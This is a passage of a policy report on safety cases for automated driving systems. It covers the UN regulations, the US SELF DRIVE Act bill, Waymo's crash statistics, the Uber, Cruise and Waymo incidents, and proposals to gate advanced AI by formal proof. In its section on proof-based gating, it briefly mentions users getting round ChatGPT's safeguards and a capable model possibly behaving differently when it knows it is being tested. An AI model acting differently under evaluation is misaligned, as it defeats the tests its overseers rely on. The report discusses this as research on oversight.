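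A short list of tests would also have been too easy to prepare for, as Symbolaris had argued about a driving test for robots. Earlier UN guidelines similarly recommended using several methods together, on the grounds that no single method could validate an ADS comprehensively. The duty to report problems is meant to catch those that all of these methods miss.

The drafters also had reason to use a safety case because it can work under both type approval and self-certification. One country can require an official to approve it, while another can let the manufacturer keep it until somebody asks for it. The international carmakers' association, OICA, praised the rules for bridging the two treaties and their different certification systems.

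This flexibility left it uncertain what is enough. The technical regulation sets no numerical limits for performance, so two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case. Under Regulation 185, a lenient authority in one country could let a car with a weak safety case into many others. When Switzerland's delegate asked whether a provision on the authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive a car approved elsewhere, the British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

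The UN group has tried to reduce these differences with a guidance document, which was still under revision in September 2026. The group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of rules. In October, GlobalAutoRegs records, the European Commission proposed harmonising the audits and requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

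The United States voted for the technical regulation but may never adopt it. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" will not copy the text into its own rules. The UN rules rely on experts to judge a manufacturer's argument, while NHTSA wants requirements that leave as little as possible to judgement.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

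A bill in Congress would bring safety cases into federal law without requiring an official to approve them. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) on 5 February 2026. It would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS.

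The case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would describe the hardware and software, the ODD, the hazard analysis, and the "acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer". It would also explain how the vehicle can, for example, recognise the limits of its ODD, obey traffic laws and respond "appropriately" to pedestrians. The bill doesn't mention formal proof, though a manufacturer could include one as evidence. It also doesn't define an appropriate response, so any proof that the vehicle responds appropriately to pedestrians would depend on the manufacturer's own definition.

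The text has a drafting error that shows why legal language is hard to turn into logic. The safety case must explain how the vehicle meets each competency in paragraph 5, but the competencies are in paragraph 4, and paragraph 5 concerns a report to Congress. A human reader can infer which paragraph was meant, but a program would look for the competencies in the wrong one.

Critics mainly object that a company could put its cars on the road before anyone outside it had seen the safety case. The manufacturer would hand the case over only "upon request". At a January hearing on an earlier draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety pointed out that the bill did not require companies to submit their cases routinely (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In the invented example, the company could launch its taxis, and an official might not discover the missing sunrise data until investigating a crash.

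The bill would also bar states from prohibiting the sale of an ADS if its manufacturer had developed the required kind of safety case, even if no one had judged that case adequate. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections and insurance. A Sidley lawyer thought the draft might still allow states to regulate vehicles already in use. It's therefore unclear whether California could keep requiring a permit before deployment, and the courts would probably have to decide.

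Latta replied that the new structure was "the most nimble and narrowly targeted" way to create a national framework. He also presented the bill as a way to fill gaps in the federal rules on public and passenger safety, according to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would fill one gap, because federal law currently requires no safety case. The trade association for autonomous vehicles said companies needed clear rules and regulatory certainty to deploy their cars nationwide.

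A practical argument also supports the sponsors. If an official had to approve a safety case for every version of every company's software, updates that fix dangerous faults might be delayed. But this is an argument against requiring approval, and Brooks's complaint was about submission. Companies could send each case to NHTSA without waiting for an answer. This would be a small burden for them and would let the agency look for problems before a crash. The sponsors don't explain in their reply why the bill leaves this out.

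The bill has stronger requirements for evidence after deployment. Manufacturers would report serious crashes, including every crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, to a national repository. Every three months they would also report how far their vehicles had driven with the ADS engaged. The mileage reports matter as much as the crash reports because both are needed to calculate crash rates. The mileage requirement would lapse five years after NHTSA issued the rule.

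On 10 February a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. All the Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026), including Debbie Dingell of Michigan, who had written the draft with Latta and then withdrawn her sponsorship. The objections concerned the limits on state power and the data companies would have to report. Dingell still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually.

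The parties agreed more easily about trucks. In May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which included a separate safety-case requirement for automated commercial vehicles. Manufacturers would have to show that such a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). This is more demanding than the SELF DRIVE Act, which lets manufacturers choose their own criteria. The committee responsible for cars hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the same package but had not reached agreement by June.

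Neither bill had become law by late 2026. Congress extended the existing transport law until 11 December, which postponed the package until after the midterm elections (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). The Democrats then won the House. Some transport campaigners wanted them to abandon the package, but Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transport committee, said that he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this Congress doesn't pass the SELF DRIVE Act by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

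### The regimes compared

In the last column of this table, "allowed" means that a manufacturer may offer a proof as part of its evidence.

| Regime | Who decides | Main evidence | Before or after deployment | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer; NHTSA can seek a recall | Compliance with equipment standards; crash reports | Mostly after | Unmentioned |
| California permits | The DMV | Test miles, safety case, incident reports | Both | Allowed |
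| SELF DRIVE Act (a bill) | The manufacturer; NHTSA sees the case on request | Safety case, crash and mileage reports | Case written before; outside review mostly after | Allowed |
| UN Regulation 157 | An approval authority | Audit, track and road tests | Mostly before | Allowed |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An approval authority | Safety management, tests, in-service reports | Both | Allowed |
| UN Regulation 185 (from about January 2027) | An approval authority | Safety management, safety case, tests, in-service reports | Both | Allowed |
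| Global Technical Regulation 26 (a template) | Each country chooses | The same as Regulation 185 | Each country chooses | Allowed |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not fully in operation) | The Secretary of State | Assessment against safety principles, monitoring | Both | Allowed |
| China's pilots | Government ministries and pilot cities | Tests, assessment of the company, monitoring | Both | Unmentioned |

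The second explanation for the absence of proof, that the law never required it, is therefore factually correct but less convincing as a cause. ISO 26262 had recommended formal verification for critical software since 2011, and a manufacturer with a useful proof could have offered it to almost any of these authorities.

Regulators also knew about formal models. NHTSA had named RSS, and UN delegates had agreed on the cut-in formula. But a track test of a cut-in also shows whether the car's sensors detect the other vehicle, which a proof about its planner cannot show.

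## What driverless cars did on the road

By the time the UN adopted its rules in June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. They had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Less than five months later, California barred them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban is consistent with the crash record because the crash comparison leaves out freeways and the incidents that led to the ban injured nobody.

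### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

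The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, exclude freeways, and count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

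The researchers also adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with 3.8, the rate the same drivers would have if they divided their miles as Waymo does. They can't make a similar adjustment for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

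Waymo also raises the human injury rate by 47 per cent, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that the national estimate may not fit them all. But its comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated, which has no such correction, also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

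The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and Waymo has no mileage figures for sober drivers alone. For a comparison with newer cars, it cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

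### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and the rest described 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that were not real crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also dropped two reports that had no usable description. These exclusions left 736 incidents.

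Companies had to report almost any contact during those years, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. A crash always counted if an airbag inflated. A complaint of pain did not count as an injury if the person left the scene. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

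Both comparisons report injury crashes, but they count them differently:

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo crashes counted | Every crash with a reported injury | Those that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human crashes counted | Police reports, plus an allowance for unreported crashes | Police reports only |
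| Area for the human rate | Weighted by where Waymo drives | The whole urban area |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82 per cent | 81 per cent |

The rates differ by a factor of more than two between methods, but the reductions are almost the same because each method treats Waymo and human drivers in a similar way. Even comparing Waymo's higher rate, from the first column, with the lower human rate, from the second, gives a reduction of 55 per cent.

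The choice of area for the human crash rate matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35 per cent fewer crashes. Their human rate covers a region that includes Oakland and quieter places nearby, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but this is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers, based on three crashes. In Waymo's larger sample, its cars had 86 per cent fewer cyclist crashes with injuries.

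Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Six of those 31 crashes may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not the car is empty, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that injured people.

The institute is independent of Waymo, though two of the three researchers have written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. It had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. No law requires companies to publish their mileage, and other companies publish little or none, so the study could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the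 current data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Which software earned the miles

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo pools the miles from every release since its driverless service began, and says that splitting them up would leave too few in each part for reliable statistics.

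The pooled record is less dated than this suggests, since the cars drove more than 80 per cent of the 271 million miles after the end of 2024. The reduction has also stayed about the same. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo study that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. This is good evidence that Waymo's way of approving releases has worked repeatedly on city streets, but weaker evidence about the release now in the cars.

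The fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that one release beats the human rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles. At Waymo's average pace since the end of 2024, that would take about five weeks. A fleet this size can therefore check a release fairly quickly, but only by exposing the public to it. Waymo uses its safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether a car is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

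### Deaths

Waymo's cars have driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test allowed no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. According to Shaban, an NBC Bay Area reporter, it was the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car ran over and killed the rider (Boing Boing (2025)). Alvarez (2026), *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes an August 2026 crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo. The law firm Reyes Law also lists three fatal crashes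 and says the records do not establish that a Waymo caused a death.

The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in its sample had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about one involvement in the study's 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal Waymo crashes in the study is only weak evidence that its cars are safer. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would have six, whereas Waymo had two by June 2026. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent.

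This suggests fewer deaths but falls just short of the usual 95 per cent standard. The human rate covers whole urban areas and leaves out Atlanta, where Waymo also drives. One more fatal crash would raise the 6 per cent to 15. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately.

For injuries on city streets, the crash record supports the explanation that the substitutes for proof were good enough. It can't yet settle the question for deaths, and it doesn't cover freeways.

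### Uber in Tempe

Teoh and colleagues mention two "infamous" crashes that reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In the first, on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. A human supervisor sat behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and went back and forth between these. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software recognized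 the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a programmed one-second delay held back the brakes. Uber had added the delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, a problem Pek and Althoff also encountered in their Munich recordings.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for doing a poor job of assessing risks and supervising its test drivers.

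The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and had more than 100 metres in which to stop. The car in the wall example would have needed 33. A verified monitor that braked for any object able to move into the car's path, whatever it was, could have saved Herzberg, but only if its environment model allowed pedestrians to cross anywhere. Engineers who left such pedestrians out of the design might well have left them out of the model too, and the theorem would then have been true but would not have applied to her.

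A proof required before deployment also would not have applied to this car, because Uber was still testing it with a supervisor. The requirement could have prevented this death only if it had covered tests on public roads.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, much as happened in Dallas three years later. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported in a recall that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and, as programmed, tried to move the car out of traffic.

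Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, so the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe did further harm. None of the proofs about following distances or escape manoeuvres covers this situation. They show that a collision cannot happen under their assumptions, and do not model what happens after one. Under RSS, the first impact might not have counted as the robotaxi's fault.

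The missing rule, that the car must not move while a person may be underneath it, is easy to write. Engineers could then prove that the planner follows the rule whenever the sensors detect a person there. In this crash the software had not located the woman, so the car would have dragged her even if its planner had been proven to follow the rule. A stricter rule requiring the car to stay put after any impact until a human has checked would have worked without better sensors. But it would also leave cars stopped in traffic after every minor collision, and someone would have had to choose it before the crash.

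California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

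A formal proof about a car cannot ensure that its manufacturer is honest. Dishonesty undermines in-service monitoring more than it undermines proof, because regulators rely on the company's reports to decide whether the cars should stay on the road.

### School buses, floods and a child

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it carries out most recalls by sending new software to the cars. It also writes the description of the fault, in a report it files with NHTSA. In one such report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company said its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, when children may be crossing the road.

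Wongpiromsarn and colleagues wrote their traffic rules in temporal logic, which has an operator for this requirement: the car stays stopped *until* the school bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in. The rule appears in every American driving manual, so anyone who had translated traffic law into logic before deployment would have included it. The recall form also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule about getting out of the way may have overridden the rule about waiting. Formal analysis is good at finding such conflicts. If the cars had stopped detecting the lights, a proof about the planner would not have helped.

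Another recall followed in May 2026. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after it detected a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Like the car in the wall example, these cars had to stop before a line, with water in place of the wall. A proof could have covered this requirement if someone had included floods in the specification. It would also have needed a braking rate for wet roads and a way to judge the water's depth from its surface.

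As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it was still developing a permanent one (NHTSA, 2026). About two weeks after the recall, it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and because cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

Some cases depend on how careful a car should be. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact. RSS has rules for people hidden from view, but somebody has to decide how fast a hidden child might run. A car that assumed a low speed could obey the rules and still hit this child, while one that assumed a high speed would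 have to crawl past every parked van. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school, which is much like the question Frazzoli had about "special care" in Swiss law.

### From the May pause to the November order

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway service in all its markets that week.

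Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). From 16 June, Waymo sent out software meant to detect these zones and keep the cars out of them. The cars returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and passengers followed gradually from late July.

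The fix did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo's later recall documents list eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In early November three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked the way. KQED reported that the DMV's order, which took effect on 11 November, cited the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every other state.

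Ten days later, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two more recalls, each of which appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed when it filed the notice. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo still had no permanent remedy for the closed lanes at the end of November and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

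Waymo says the eleven autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in its crash rates. Crash rates are also a poor warning of this kind of danger because statisticians usually treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for human drivers, who make their own mistakes, but Waymo's cars share their software, and seven of them made the same mistake on one day. If a road crew had been standing in those lanes, a single fault could have led to several deaths that day.

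The cars already had something like a runtime monitor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as "a hard backstop". This layer itself uses AI, and Waymo doesn't say that anyone has proved it correct. Even a perfect check of this kind would let a car drive smoothly between two cones if it had no information that the lane was closed.

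### Which failures a proof would have stopped

The table sorts the cases by their likely causes. The classification is this report's own, not the investigators' or regulators'. It assumes a law that required a proof about the car's driving decisions before deployment. The proof would take the sensors' accuracy as given.

| Case | Likely cause | Would the proof have stopped it? | Gaps in the record |
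|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Failed perception, wrong specification, company conduct | Possibly, if the model let pedestrians cross anywhere and the law covered supervised tests | Few |
| Cruise, the dragging, 2023 | Failed perception, wrong specification | Unlikely | Few |
| Cruise, its reports to regulators | Company conduct | No | What the company intended |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrong specification or ordinary software fault | Probably, if the cars still saw the bus's signals | Why the cars moved off |
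| Waymo, child near a school, 2026 | Perhaps wrong specification | Depends on how fast the model let a hidden child run | Whether a more cautious car would have avoided the child |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Wrong specification, or conditions outside the environment model | Possibly, if the specification mentioned floods | How well the cars judged depth |
| Waymo, construction zones, April and May 2026 | Failed perception, wrong specification | Only where the priorities were wrong | How many entries had each cause |
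| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Why the June fix failed |
| Waymo, police traffic break, 2026 | Probably conditions outside the environment model | Unlikely | What the car detected |
| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Whether the cars misread the signals or ignored them |

The table makes formal proof look more useful than it should, because a missing rule is easy to write once a car has broken it. A fairer test is whether somebody would have written the rule beforehand. Duggirala's plan to turn a driving manual into formulas would have produced the rules on school buses, closed lanes and police signals, but probably not one about a person under the car.

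No case in the table is clearly an ordinary software fault of the kind that formal methods find best, such as the one in Zenuity's lane-change module. Either companies remove most of these faults before release, or the public descriptions are too brief to reveal them. Proof might still save engineers a great deal of time during development, but that saving would not appear in crash reports or recalls.

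The IIHS study also allows a rough estimate of how much a perfect proof could have improved the crash rate. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 crashes and might have been in another 5. If a proof had guaranteed that the car would never be the main contributor, and so prevented all ten crashes, the rate would have fallen from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles, or from 68 to 73 per cent below the human rate. Most of the remaining crashes happened because somebody else drove badly, and Mobileye's engineers had never claimed that a proof could prevent those.

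## Proposals to gate AI systems by proof, and the use of cars as an example

No vehicle regulator has required a proof of safety, but since 2023 several AI researchers have argued that advanced AI should not run without one. They go further than Platzer's group or Frazzoli did for cars, because they want the requirement to be binding. Driverless cars have become a test case in this debate because if nobody can prove that a car is safe, there seems little hope of proving it for a system that can write software, give medical advice and plan experiments.

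### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the fullest proposal, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. The AI system can remain a black box, provided that each output is verified before it takes effect.

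The wall example has the same parts. The equations of motion are the world model, the rule that the car must never pass the wall is the specification, and the derivation of the stopping distance serves as the verifier.

The guarantee can also be probabilistic. Suppose a verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The probability that the plan is safe in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the plan has 100,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. A system that acts ten times a second takes 100,000 steps in less than three hours, so someone would have to show that the world model is extremely reliable.

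Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone can ever be enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A more capable model might also recognise when it was being tested and behave differently.

One example is a driverless car. Its specification is a rulebook of the kind nuTonomy used, and its world model covers the other road users, the road layout, the weather and the car's own parts. Runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about the operational design domain still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules, because it isn't safe to switch off the controller of a moving car. Nobody has built this car, but the design combines parts that vehicle researchers had already developed separately.

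Above some threshold of risk or capability, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to demonstrate such a guarantee.

### Chips that run only proved code

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had proposed a stricter requirement, that powerful AI systems consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would check the proof and run only code that passed. All providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build in this check, so the hardware itself would enforce the gate.

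They compared this with drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a drug. But drug companies satisfy those experts with clinical trials, which are more like track tests and supervised driving than like a mathematical proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected the deployed system to generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A network would learn a skill, and AI tools would then convert what it had learned into code. Guaranteed Safe AI, which both men helped write, doesn't require this conversion. It also allows an unproved network to be used if its outputs are checked, as the safety layer in the BMW trials checked those of a deliberately bad planner.

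"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) starts from the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. It argues that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. The argument is sound for a property of the computer itself, such as never revealing a secret key, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't carry over to a rule that a car never hits anyone, because the road is not part of the computer. A proof about the car also needs a model of the car's environment, which can be wrong, as it was for the car on ice.

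### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The agency hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

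Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but he began to reconsider in late 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs.

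His successor as director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the agency cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot while it was still possible that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, and the programme ends in late 2027.

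This resembles the third explanation for why cars are deployed without proofs, which is that companies would not wait. AI developers released capable models before the researchers had a proof-based gate to offer. The Ministry of Defence retreated from requiring proofs after 14 years, and ARIA stopped counting on such a requirement after about two.

### The argument over cars

In September 2024, David Manheim defended provable safety in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He was replying to critics who thought proof was useless for anything involving the physical world and messy human systems. He wanted one concrete case in which proof could work, and did not claim that it would make AI safe in general.

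Manheim's proposed design started with a small, verified operating-system core. Engineers would use ordinary reliability methods to measure how often the car's sensors failed, and its driving would follow Mobileye's RSS formulas. Since real cars drive with neural networks, he added an outer layer of simple, verified code that would block any command that broke the rules. He wrote that this would keep the network "in a provably safe box", but would not make it a safe driver.

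Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car has to estimate the uncertainty in its perception. Engineers can measure this uncertainty for scenes like those in the training data, Dietterich wrote, but cannot guarantee that a vision system will recognise something new as new. The car also has to predict the movements of toddlers, deer and kangaroos, and of people on kinds of vehicle that have only just gone on sale. He added that safety has to be maintained after deployment, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to it.

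Manheim accepted the general claim but said it did not rule out his narrower goal, a car that does not *cause* accidents. He compared this with writing code that has no known technical weaknesses, which is worth doing even though a con artist can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich supported reducing such weaknesses and suggested a more accurate name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", because the proof holds only if its assumptions do. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they reduced the assumptions. Manheim liked the suggestion and changed the title of his post.

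Another commenter, Oliver, objected to the use of RSS. Manheim had written that if everyone followed the rules, the cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver called this obviously false, because the road might be slippery or the software might misread its layout. He thought RSS was "miles away" from formalising how to avoid an accident, and said it didn't even mention pedestrians.

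Manheim pointed out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do cover pedestrians. Oliver conceded this but called their treatment "extremely cursory". He also accepted that the paper contained valid proofs about a very simplified world. Manheim corrected his sentence to say that the cars would only *cause* accidents when their sensors were wrong, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and events such as lightning strikes.

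Oliver and Manheim still disagreed about whether blame was the right test. Oliver thought that a car could drive recklessly near pedestrians and still comply with RSS if it made wrong assumptions about how they would behave. Manheim replied that no system could prevent all harm around it unless it had the powers of a "universal dictator", and that people don't expect human drivers to prevent all harm either.

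Oliver was right to object to the original sentence, because the car on ice is a counterexample to it. Manheim left slippery roads to traditional engineering analysis, but Koopman and colleagues had found that braking conditions could change the safe distance by hundreds of metres. Dietterich's objection applies to the Cruise crash, where a proof about the planner would not have corrected the software's misreading.

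A third commenter wrote that the outer layer would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The BMW trials suggest that the first concern is exaggerated, since the check rarely rejected a human driver's plan, although the check assumed that other drivers obeyed the law. The second concern has more support. *Certified Control*, from a group at MIT, identifies three properties that a runtime monitor needs and argues that the classic design cannot have all three in an autonomous vehicle.

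### Dickson's objection

A month before Manheim's post, Andrew Dickson criticised the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to that. Even if they did, he wrote, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data on starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

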